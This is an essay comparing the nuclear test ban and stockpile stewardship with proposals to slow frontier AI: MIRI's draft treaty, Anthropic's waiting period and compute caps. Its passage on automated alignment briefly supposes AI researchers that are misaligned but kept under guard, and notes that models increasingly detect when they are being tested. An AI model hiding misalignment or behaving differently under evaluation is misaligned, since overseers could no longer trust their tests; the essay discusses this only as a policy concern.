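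His third objection was that only half of the weapons had every modern safety feature, and that the rest could not get these features without tests. But in 1993 the laboratories had proposed only one such improvement, which the Navy did not want.

Robinson's criticism of verification was harder to dismiss, because he had led the American delegation that negotiated the inspection rules for the Threshold Test Ban Treaty. The Senate had approved that treaty in 1990 by 98 votes to none. Robinson called the zero-yield standard "unverifiable" and, according to Ellis, wanted an international limit based on what instruments could detect. He thought the United States would observe an absolute zero while other countries would not. Clinton's choice of zero yield had made the ban easier to negotiate, but it also gave opponents an objection that no laboratory programme could resolve.

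Party politics also affected the treaty. It had been before the Foreign Relations Committee for two years when, at the end of September 1999, Trent Lott, the Republican leader, suddenly offered a vote within two weeks. The Democrats, who had been demanding a vote, accepted, but soon realised they would lose. Postponing the vote required unanimous consent, and James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican, objected. According to an Arms Control Association commentary, 17 Republicans joined a last-minute effort to defer the vote.

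On 13 October the treaty got 48 votes in favour and 51 against, with Robert Byrd answering "present", according to the Congressional Record (1999). It fell 19 votes short of the 67 it needed. Only four Republicans voted for it.

The Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* blames miscalculation by the treaty's supporters, party divisions, senators who did not understand the issues, and Clinton's failure to run a sustained campaign. Lott said the vote was about the treaty's substance. The association had campaigned for ratification, so it had reason to prefer a political explanation, but the pattern of votes supports that explanation, because honest doubts about plutonium or seismology would probably not have divided the Senate so neatly by party.

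Even so, a better campaign might not have won. In 1995 the Heritage Foundation estimated that Clinton was 23 votes short. If that estimate was roughly right, four years of stewardship had gained him very few votes.

The safeguards also seem to have changed few votes. Before the final vote, the Senate agreed to make them binding on future presidents, but that agreement lapsed when the treaty failed. The Congressional Research Service later pointed out that safeguards can win over undecided senators because the two sides can bargain over them, whereas debating a treaty's pros and cons may change few minds. Kennedy had won Everett Dirksen's support this way in 1963, but the rushed timetable in 1999 left little room for bargaining.

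International Information Programs' *Congressional Report* (1999), from a US government information service, found a consensus among the Republicans that the country should still keep its moratorium on testing, and Clinton promised to do so. President Obama said in 2009 that he would pursue ratification "immediately and aggressively", but he never brought the treaty to a vote.

### How the annual assessment works

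The United States conducted its last nuclear test, Divider, in September 1992. Since then, the main official evidence that the weapons still work has been the annual assessment, which grew out of Shalikashvili's suggestion in 1995.

Stewardship begins with technicians taking apart sample weapons of each type to look for faults. In 1999 Browne said that each year they found at least one problem in every type that might need attention. Some problems came from ageing and others from manufacturing.

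Ellis reports Tarter's explanation of the next steps, which Tarter compared to a medical check-up. If inspectors find a crack or corrosion, scientists go back to the nuclear test data for that weapon, use experiments and simulations to estimate how the fault would affect its performance, and ask other experts for their opinions. The laboratory can then monitor the fault or have the factories repair the weapon. Some parts are replaced on a fixed schedule even if nobody has found anything wrong.

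Each laboratory collects the evidence on its weapons, and scientists and managers from across the programme review it. The laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command then give their judgement, including on whether a nuclear test is necessary.

In December 1998 the third of these annual reviews concluded that no test was needed. Officials have reported the same result since. Brandon Williams, Trump's choice to run the NNSA, told senators in April 2025 that he would not advise explosive testing.

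The reviews could have turned out differently. Browne told the Senate that the laboratories had already found several problems that they would most likely have resolved with a nuclear test in earlier years, but had resolved them all without one. This is some of the strongest testimony for stewardship, because it described real defects and came from a director who was worried about the programme. It also complicates the critics' claim that the laboratories had rarely needed tests to deal with defects.

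The record still has limits. A director who reported that stewardship had failed would cast doubt on the programme that funds much of the laboratory's work, which is a reason to be reassuring. But a serious problem can also help justify a bigger budget. Review teams from other laboratories make a self-serving assessment less likely, but they belong to the same small community. The assessments also record experts' confidence in the weapons, which nobody has checked against a nuclear test since 1992.

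After retiring from Sandia, Robinson told a Heritage Foundation panel that the uncertainty "continues to grow today", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

### What the Academies concluded

The National Academy of Sciences gave a more independent answer in a 2002 study. Its panel included two former laboratory directors: Harold Agnew, who had argued against Carter's ban, and Al Narath, who had bargained with O'Leary. The panel concluded that the United States could remain confident in its existing weapons under the treaty if the weapons complex had adequate resources and focused them properly on that task. It saw no reason why methods of finding and fixing faults could not improve at least as fast as the weapons aged.

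This contradicted Schlesinger's claim that confidence must decline. He had thought research could only slow the steady losses from ageing, while the panel thought it could keep up with them.

A second Academies study, published in 2012, found that the technical capabilities for maintaining the weapons were better than the first panel had expected. It judged that the country could keep the weapons safe and reliable without explosive tests for the foreseeable future, given sufficient resources and a national commitment to stewardship. The directors had set the same conditions in 1999.

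Neither study established that the programme needed every large facility it had. The 2012 panel reached its favourable conclusion before the National Ignition Facility achieved ignition.

### How long does plutonium last?

In 1999 the most worrying unknown was how plutonium ages. Browne told the Senate that nobody knew whether the plutonium pits would deteriorate gradually, leaving time to replace them, or fail within a short period, making many weapons unreliable at once. The United States could make very few new pits at the time, so it could not have quickly replaced them after a sudden failure.

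The laboratories could not wait 50 years to see how plutonium ages, so they made samples that aged faster by adding plutonium-238. This isotope decays about 275 times as fast as plutonium-239, which makes up most of a pit. A sample with a few per cent of it accumulates decades of radiation damage and helium in a few years. Scientists measured how these samples changed, compared them with metal from old pits and used computer models to estimate when the changes would start to affect a primary.

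JASON reviewed this work in 2006 and found that, considering plutonium ageing alone, most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years. For the others, the laboratories had proposed remedies or begun to apply them. In 2012 Livermore reported no unexpected changes in samples aged to the equivalent of about 150 years.

These results were much better than Browne had feared, and they supported the critics who had expected pits to last 50 years or more.

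By 2019, JASON no longer thought the existing research on plutonium ageing was enough to rely on. It did not say that pits were failing, but it told the government that this research had not received enough priority over the previous decade, and that a focused programme was needed to determine when ageing would seriously affect the primaries. Until then, it recommended restarting pit production as quickly as possible, as insurance.

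A plutonium sample artificially aged for a few years may not match a pit that has spent a century in storage, because some changes depend on time or temperature as well as on the number of radioactive decays. Even so, there is no public evidence that ageing plutonium has made a nuclear test necessary.

### Schlesinger's forecasts, 30 years on

The former defense secretaries had asked senators to imagine 30 years without a test, a point the United States reached in September 2022. The secretaries were right about the staff. A designer who was 30 at the time of Divider is now about 64, and most of that generation has retired, so the country increasingly relies on people who have never checked their judgement against a nuclear explosion.

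Schlesinger was wrong when he said in 1997 that even much faster computers would be unable to simulate a weapon in three dimensions. Two years later Tarter reported that Livermore's new computers had calculated three-dimensional effects that scientists had long suspected of influencing a weapon's performance.

He had also feared that Congress would lose interest in the programme once the treaty was ratified. Because the Senate rejected the treaty, nobody can say whether he was right, though research spending has roughly kept up with inflation.

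### New pressure on the moratorium

The recent threats to the moratorium began with a political decision rather than a fault in a weapon. In November 2023 President Putin signed a law revoking Russia's ratification of the treaty. Russian officials said this gave the two countries the same status, since the United States had signed the treaty without ratifying it. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did.

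On 29 October 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that, because of other countries' testing programmes, he had told the Department of War, his name for the Pentagon, to "start testing our Nuclear Weapons on an equal basis". The instruction was confusing because the Pentagon tests missiles and bombers, while the Energy Department is responsible for nuclear explosions. Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, so Trump might have meant delivery systems. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) could not work out whether he meant delivery systems or nuclear explosions.

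His officials did not settle the question:

- **J. D. Vance, the vice president,** said that the arsenal sometimes had to be tested to make sure it worked, then added: "We know that it does work properly."
- **Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary,** spoke of "resuming testing" and said the Pentagon would work with the Energy Department.
- **Chris Wright, the energy secretary,** said that the planned tests were of the other parts of a weapon and were "not nuclear explosions".

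Wright described work that the laboratories were already doing, and his department would have to carry out any nuclear test. His version is therefore the best guide to what the government was preparing at the time.

The phrase "equal basis" could still mean an experiment that slightly exceeds criticality, since American officials have accused Russia and China of very small nuclear tests. JASON's 1995 findings suggest that the laboratories would learn very little from such an experiment.

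Experts interviewed by Defense News (Losey 2025, *Experts*) thought full tests would be unnecessary and expensive. They expected that if the United States tested, other countries would too, and would catch up with American knowledge. This argument for the moratorium depends on American self-interest, so it would hold even if nobody cared about disarmament.

Putin responded on 5 November 2025 by ordering officials to draw up proposals on possible preparations for a test. In September 2026 the Russian foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, but said Russia was still observing its own, according to the state broadcaster RT.

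By early December 2026 the United States had still not carried out a nuclear explosive test, though it had continued its permitted experiments. In October, Daryl Kimball, who campaigns for the treaty, said that both the treaty and the moratorium faced "unprecedented new challenges". In the same remarks, published as the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), he pointed out that the public seismic data on the alleged Chinese test of 2020 were inconclusive.

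### Technical and political reasons to test

For the weapons that existed in 1992, stewardship has removed most of the technical case for testing. The laboratories have found and resolved defects, the Academies have twice reached favourable conclusions, and early fears about plutonium have eased. A test would still provide information, so it would always be desirable under Schlesinger's standard of the greatest possible confidence. But the government only needs enough confidence to rely on the weapons, and the laboratory directors have said for three decades that they have that confidence.

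The technical case for testing could become stronger again if the weapons change. The former defense secretaries warned in 1999 that the country would eventually have to replace its pits without testing the new ones. The W87-1 warhead will contain new pits. Robinson thought designers could adapt many previously tested designs without a nuclear test, but would be unwise to put a sophisticated untested design into the stockpile. How long the directors can do without tests therefore depends partly on how cautious the designers are.

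Stewardship could never remove the political reasons to test. A president may want to answer a rival, show resolve or pressure another government, and better simulations of American weapons do not help with any of these. They also cannot show whether China tested a bomb at Lop Nur. Vance could say that the arsenal worked and support more testing in the same statement because reliability was only one reason to test.

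Stewardship has made it harder to present a nuclear test done for political reasons as a technical necessity. In 1978 the directors told Carter that they could not maintain adequate confidence without tests, and opponents of the ban could cite them. A president who wants to test today would have to explain why the directors do not ask for a test in their annual reports.

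## A draft treaty that would ban frontier AI training and the research behind it

The CTBT prohibits nuclear explosions but not weapons research. Its nearest AI counterpart is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit large training runs and much of the research that makes AI more capable. Scher, Abecassis and their two colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. They concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

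A much shorter text, the Statement on Superintelligence, had attracted wide support a month earlier. Organised by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, it calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers will do it "safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The signatories include the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

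Scher and colleagues offer their draft as a picture of what this ban could look like. But people who signed the Statement did not necessarily endorse anything like the draft. The Statement covers only superintelligence, while the draft would stop the training of models weaker than some already in use, because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues also don't list public support among the conditions for lifting the ban.

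### Limits on training and chips

Training a model means adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. The draft therefore relies on FLOP thresholds, which limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The highest threshold is 10^24 operations.

| Operations used | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | No report or approval needed |
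| 10^22 to 10^24 | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Above 10^23, for further training of a model that predates the agreement | Prohibited |

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the treaty's limit. By then, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24. Anyone can download many of these, so the treaty would still allow people to use them and would prohibit only large modifications.

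A developer planning a run in the middle band must submit the code, give the coalition's technical staff access to the data and estimate the number of operations. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site must then both approve the run in writing. The technical staff can pause the run later if the model's abilities or behaviour look worrying. They can also exempt particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 operations, unless the United States or China objects.

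The draft requires any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a declared and monitored site, in order to slow down cheating. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models on them. Sixteen H100s at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would need a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so an unmonitored group could do small training runs but would struggle to break the main limit.

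The authors cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit as a precedent for setting a numerical threshold. The comparison fails in one important respect, because a kiloton was the same in 1990 as in 1974, whereas developers get more out of each arithmetic operation every year.

### Why the authors would restrict research

According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues rely on, the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level of capability has fallen about threefold a year. Researchers achieve this by finding better algorithms and data. If N is the number needed today, the number needed after t years is

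N / 3^t

At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then train it on 16 chips in about a week without telling anyone. To prevent this, the coalition would have to cut its limits to a third every year and monitor ever smaller groups of chips. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, which the authors consider morally undesirable even if possible.

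They have two further reasons. The first is that progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed about sevenfold, which is nearly two years of ordinary progress at once. The second is that someone might find a quite different approach that needs far less computing.

Some people consider jumps of this kind a small risk. A contributor to *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, which discusses a rival proposal, thinks that sudden design improvements that work with little computing have been rare. This is a reasonable objection to the second and third arguments, but the first does not depend on such jumps.

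The threefold trend might slow once the limits on chips took effect, because researchers need computing to test their ideas. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, reports that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. But he also cites a study which found that about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 had needed fewer than eight H100s' worth of computing. The draft leaves groups of chips twice that size unmonitored, so limits on chips would slow research without stopping it. This is the best argument for some restriction on research, though it doesn't settle how broad the restriction should be.

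### What Article VIII covers

Article VIII restricts research that would "materially advance toward" superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. It names four kinds:

- better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring, or of getting round the thresholds
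- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications stays legal as long as it doesn't advance general abilities. The article encourages work on medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials, climate models and robots for specific tasks.

The commentary is stricter than the article, because in it the authors extend the ban to any work that could reduce the computing needed for training. A method that saved 10% would be illegal by that standard, though such a saving is hard to call dramatic. Many small savings can add up to a threefold fall in a year. Officials might let much of that trend continue if they followed the article's wording, but following the commentary would require them to ban a large part of AI research.

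An earlier version of the text, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was closer to the commentary. It restricted any improvement in the capability or efficiency of frontier methods and all research into AI other than machine learning.

Article VIII divides restricted research into "controlled" and "prohibited" work. Scientists may continue controlled research if their government monitors it and lets the coalition review it. Nobody may do prohibited research, and governments must not fund, host, teach or publish it. The article doesn't assign any of the four kinds of research to either class. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would do that later and could move the boundary between the classes. The United States and China could each veto its decisions.

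The authors want this flexibility because AI changes quickly. But it also means that a scientist could not tell from the text whether a given project would be legal, and a government could not tell how much research it was agreeing to stop. The CTBT doesn't define a nuclear explosion either, but disputes about that term concern a narrow range of experiments close to the critical point. The undefined area in the draft could include most of what AI companies' research departments do.

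### Checking methods and people

For training runs above 10^22 operations, developers may use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist. Inspectors check the training code against the list before the run starts. This also helps enforce the research ban, because an unfamiliar method in the code is a sign of restricted research. Scher suggests having an AI system read the code and report only violations, so that inspectors don't learn a company's secrets.

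The check works only on runs that developers declare. To find secret research, governments would interview scientists who had worked on restricted topics, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. The authors think this is feasible because the leading companies together have only about 5,000 technical staff. Even so, in his August talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

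AI-driven successor training would make this harder. The draft has no separate rule for it, since Article VIII applies to prohibited research whether people or AI systems do it. The authors judged in their 2025 commentary that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance such research much by themselves, so inspectors could concentrate on new training and let existing models run. By June 2026, Scher expected that AI systems would be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect.

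Whistleblowers and interviews are of little use against a model running on a hidden computer. Inspectors would have to monitor what models were working on, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher also raises the possibility of capping computer code at 5% of a new model's training data, so that it would be worse at AI research. None of this would help with capable models that people had already copied, so a research ban gets harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

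### Where alignment research stands

Alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend. The ban is supposed to last until this work succeeds, yet no article funds it or names it among the permitted fields. It is legal by default, because the draft allows whatever it doesn't restrict, but some of it would run into the rules:

| Alignment work | Treatment under the draft |
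|---|---|
| Studying how an existing model works inside | Allowed, in a monitored site if it needs more than 16 H100s |
| Training a small model, up to 10^22 operations, with a new method | No approval needed, unless the method counts as restricted research |
| Training a larger model with a new method | Needs approval, and the method must first go on the list |
| Training a model above 10^24 operations in order to study it | Prohibited without an exemption |

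The draft mentions "safety evaluations" among the activities that could receive an exemption, which would help people who test models for dangerous abilities. The draft is less clear about what would happen to someone who invented a training method that made models both more honest and more capable. The Research Controls division could class the method as controlled, but the text does not require it to.

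The earlier version invited member countries to contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and on interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Scher and colleagues left this out of the November version. Their appendices recommend paying for safety research before an agreement, and describe a later stage in which the world "directs capacity" towards alignment. But the appendices present the stages as a hypothetical scenario and give no budget. Under the articles, the only research the coalition is to lead is on better ways of monitoring chips.

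The draft therefore has no substitute research channel like the one Clinton promised in his 1995 safeguards. The authors don't discuss what such a channel would cost for AI.

The draft treaty's articles offer displaced researchers nothing definite. The commentary acknowledges that technical experts may lose their jobs because of the agreement, and points to the International Science and Technology Center, which from 1994 gave Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills. It also cites the American programme that hired German rocket engineers after the Second World War as evidence that a state can control researchers by paying them well. The articles include neither measure, and instead require each country to punish violations severely enough to deter them.

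The draft treaty treats owners of AI chips slightly better. An appendix suggests that governments could buy their chips, or subsidise their electricity if they move the chips to monitored sites.

Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Clinton needed the laboratory directors' agreement, but the draft seems to be based on the assumption that leaders frightened enough to sign won't need the researchers' agreement. Governments may have the legal power to act without it, but the coalition would still want many of these researchers to do alignment work, inspect training code and report cheating. Offering them jobs would probably help with all of that.

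### Could AI do the alignment research?

One objection to a long ban is that AI systems could soon do alignment research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. OpenAI had a team working towards this but disbanded it, and automated alignment research is a main focus of a team at Anthropic. Scher and colleagues accept that automating alignment research might work if companies were far more cautious than they are now, but they call the plan "an irresponsible gamble".

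They argue that the early systems may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, while systems that are good enough may be too dangerous to build before anyone has solved it. They also argue that developers would need the AI researchers either to be aligned already or to do useful work under guard despite being misaligned. They think both are unlikely, and that it would be hard to know whether either had been achieved. Scher adds some support for the last point, noting that models are increasingly aware of being tested and that current evaluation methods don't handle this well.

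Critics of the draft reply that alignment researchers need computing, money, talented colleagues and capable models as well as time. They need the models both as assistants and as subjects for experiments, so a ban on AI research would, on this view, slow alignment badly. These critics think developers can probably keep moderately powerful systems under control and get valuable work from them. They favor continuing to build stronger models until control becomes doubtful.

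Many of them prefer something like Plan A, a proposal published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes it as a road map for avoiding a badly controlled surge in AI capabilities. Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview about the plan, explain that the United States and China would again make a verified deal, but each country would regulate its own companies. The plan's designers would make research open instead of banning it. The essay *Total research transparency would be nice* says this is meant to let each side work on safety without worrying that the other is cutting corners.

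The dispute depends on whether there is a range of AI systems capable enough to make real progress on alignment but still weak enough to control. Nobody has shown that this range exists, or how wide it is. Continuing to build stronger models would be disastrous if there is no such range, but if there is one, the draft treaty would give up a large amount of help with alignment.

The authors doubt that AI can do alignment research, which makes the draft treaty's lack of funding for that research harder to defend. If they are right, people will have to do all of it, and they will need salaries and computers for as long as the ban lasts. The authors could reject automation and still include a large programme for human researchers in the treaty.

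### How the ban would end

The agreement would have no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions once the alignment field was strong, with a "years-long track record" of solving problems and a settled consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. They expect this could take decades. MIRI's *Summary* likewise describes the agreement as a way to gain time for research into the safe design of superhuman minds.

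Ending the ban would thus depend on research that it doesn't fund and might partly prohibit. Alignment researchers could also build a record of success only on existing models and new ones below the limits, while the authors expect much tougher problems to appear only in more advanced systems. Weapons scientists have a milder version of this problem with untested designs, but they can at least compare their codes with real explosions, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to check an alignment method against.

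For this reason, critics complain that the draft has no exit plan. They add that war games of such agreements often end with the agreement collapsing. If that happened, the years gained would be worth little unless people had used them to make progress.

Defenders answer that the coalition's governing body is the exit plan. It could relax the limits when developers produced convincing evidence that a particular system was safe, and it would know far more by then than anyone drafting rules today. Alignment researchers who needed more computing power could ask for it, and the coalition could build them a data centre. The critics respond that once the body starts approving stronger models, the result is much the same as Plan A, so it would be better to plan for that from the start.

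The defenders are right that nobody can write a detailed safety test for a system that doesn't exist yet. But the articles omit even the general conditions, which appear only in the paper's discussion. The articles provide for a review conference every three years and let the Executive Council, whose first two members would be the United States and China, amend the treaty by consensus. They don't require anyone to assess progress in alignment research.

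A country could leave the draft treaty on its own, using almost the same words about "supreme interests" that Clinton relied on in Safeguard F. A country that withdraws from the CTBT may test again, but one that left the draft treaty would have to give a year's notice and remove or disable its large groups of AI chips. If it then tried to build superintelligence, other members could sabotage its computers or, as a last resort, attack them. Withdrawal would therefore not help a government that had come to believe it could proceed safely. It would have to persuade both the United States and China, and either could keep the ban in force indefinitely by saying that the evidence was not yet good enough.

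## Waiting periods and compute caps on AI that improves AI

The MIRI draft would stop developers from training stronger models. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a milder proposal in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait in the meantime. The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, likes the idea but thinks it would gain far too little time. It also favours limits on the computing power that developers may use to make AI more capable.

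### How much of the work AI already does

Any rule on AI-driven successor training has to define it, which is difficult because AI already does much of the work of developing AI. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* reports that models now write most of the code at the big AI developers, though four years earlier they could barely write a sensible line. But Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

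Both statements can be true of the same company. If an engineer tells a model what to change and the model writes every line, AI has written the code, but a person has directed the work. Neither statement shows how much faster research has become.

The evidence on how much AI speeds up AI development is mixed. In October DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its progress from AI. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that by late November DeepMind was crediting self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini models. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation.

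Companies have commercial reasons to describe their models as powerful, and Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, so outside assessments are more useful. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, considers a November report on Anthropic by the evaluation group METR substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away if nobody slows down. That forecast also depends on how quickly faster research leads to superintelligence, which is much harder to check than how Anthropic's engineers work today.

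Amodei says that AI cannot yet build its own successor without human intervention and understanding, but may be able to soon. He calls this "full RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and thinks it would be dangerous for any company to attempt it. At the other extreme, models have for years done jobs such as writing code to filter training data.

A ban on all AI assistance would outlaw a large part of ordinary engineering. A ban on only full automation would prohibit nothing that companies do now, and they could evade it later by having an engineer approve plans that nobody had properly understood. Weapons scientists have a physical boundary, the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself, but AI development has no obvious equivalent.

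### The 60-to-90-day rule and the 14-day trial

Under a waiting period, regulators would check whether a model is significantly more capable than earlier ones and how long ago the developer trained it, so nobody would have to decide how much automation is too much. Researchers could keep using older models during the wait. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days and would let a qualified government agency lengthen it substantially.

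He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor and so keeps the chain reaction from speeding up. The waiting period would similarly slow things down each time a better model helps build the next one.

The speed limit is one of five principles that Amodei wants in the law. Companies would also have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

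The evaluators matter to the waiting period because someone has to see what a company is doing with a model it hasn't released. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence "advocated similar steps across the industry", but he still wants Congress to require them.

Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Amodei describes it as an experiment and may extend it. The company has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It has moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others.

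Reuters, in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026), took the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. That is probably right, since Amodei thinks the longer wait would be safer and is asking for a law requiring everyone to adopt it.

### What researchers may do during the wait

Anthropic's commitment covers "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models". Safety and security work can still use the new model during the 14-day waiting period, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the plan (Parekh, 2026). This exemption makes safety research the substitute for the restricted work, as stockpile stewardship was for nuclear testing, but none of the five principles guarantees it money or computers.

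The exemption could still give safety research a small advantage. For two weeks, alignment researchers at Anthropic would have a better assistant than their colleagues working on capabilities.

The word "aimed" makes the rule depend on the researcher's purpose, which is often hard to establish. Suppose a safety team asks the new model to find out why an older one ignores instructions. The team may discover a training method that makes models more obedient and also better at long tasks. The work began as safety research, but the capability team will want the result. A company could also be tempted to describe doubtful projects as safety work, and an outside evaluator would have to know the research well to object.

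A stricter version is easier to police. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that a developer may use a new model only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed. The wait would start at 10 days and would probably need to rise, perhaps to 90, because some faults, such as those involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents, take longer to appear.

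In this version, the waiting period starts when the developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact internal numbers. If those numbers change afterwards, the fingerprint no longer matches, so the developer can't test one model and use another. The auditor could allow early use of a named model in an emergency, such as to counter another model that was already causing damage.

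The two rules treat safety research differently: annawang's allows the new model to be used only for testing, while Anthropic's prohibits one use and allows all others. An auditor could much more easily check that a company is only running tests than judge the aim of each research project. But a testing-only rule would also keep alignment researchers from using the new model as an assistant, which may be one of its best uses.

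Under annawang's rule, developers could keep training a model during its waiting period. In the post, annawang rejects a ban on further training because it would lead developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the pause and could apply them all at once when training resumed.

### How much time a wait would buy

A 60-day wait does not delay progress by 60 days per model, because research continues with the old one. Suppose a developer does research at speed 1 with its current model and would do it at speed 1.5 with a new one. During the wait it completes 60 units of work instead of 90. Afterwards, the new model makes up the missing 30 units in 20 days, so the wait has cost 20 days. If W is the length of the wait, and the two speeds are s_old and s_new, then

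delay per model = W × (1 − s_old / s_new)

If the new model tripled the speed, the same wait would cost 40 days. If it were no better at research, the wait would cost nothing. The wait is thus most effective when each model is a much better researcher than the last, which is the situation Amodei is worried about. (Real research also depends on people and computing power, so this exaggerates the effect of a better model.)

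How often a company finishes a new model matters too. If it finished one every ten days, a 60-day rule would keep its research about six models behind, while a 14-day rule would keep it only one or two behind.

The AI Futures Project has a much more detailed model of how AI might speed up its own development. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) used it to estimate the effect of both waits. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

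| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do all AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60–90 days) | Lifland |
| Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) | Gould and Bostock |

The later milestones move further, presumably because developers would go through more waits before reaching them.

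Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions, and he describes the uncertainty as high. His estimate for the longer wait assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. His estimate for the shorter wait assumes that it stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. His results agree with those of Gould and Bostock, but this is only weak confirmation because both rely on the AI Futures Project's modelling.

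The assumption about small improvements could matter a great deal. Amodei's rule applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might make ten small improvements and argue that none was significant. In annawang's version, the rule covers a model once it is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up to a large one. A developer would face a penalty if it claimed a model was not covered and later found that it was.

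In September Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for alignment. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not add that much time. A rough linear extrapolation from their two results suggests that gaining an extra year would require a waiting period of about six months. The AI Futures Project has discussed a longer period, in which only models trained at least nine months earlier could help with AI research.

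Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining looks even smaller on this measure. In Lifland's modelling, it delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The company's researchers keep working during the postponement, so they can start the run with better methods. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the postponement can be a real commercial sacrifice even if it does little to slow AI down.

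### Limiting computing power

An AI R&D compute cap limits the computing power a developer may use for research into more capable AI. It covers the experiments researchers do between training runs, whereas the FLOP thresholds in the MIRI draft apply to each training run. It also applies at all times, whichever model researchers use to help them.

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 for capability research, 10,000 for safety research and 50,000 to serve customers. A cap of 20,000 on capability research would free 20,000 chips without restricting the other two uses. The company could use them to triple its safety research, but it could also sell the extra capacity to customers, because a simple cap would not require it to spend the chips on safety.

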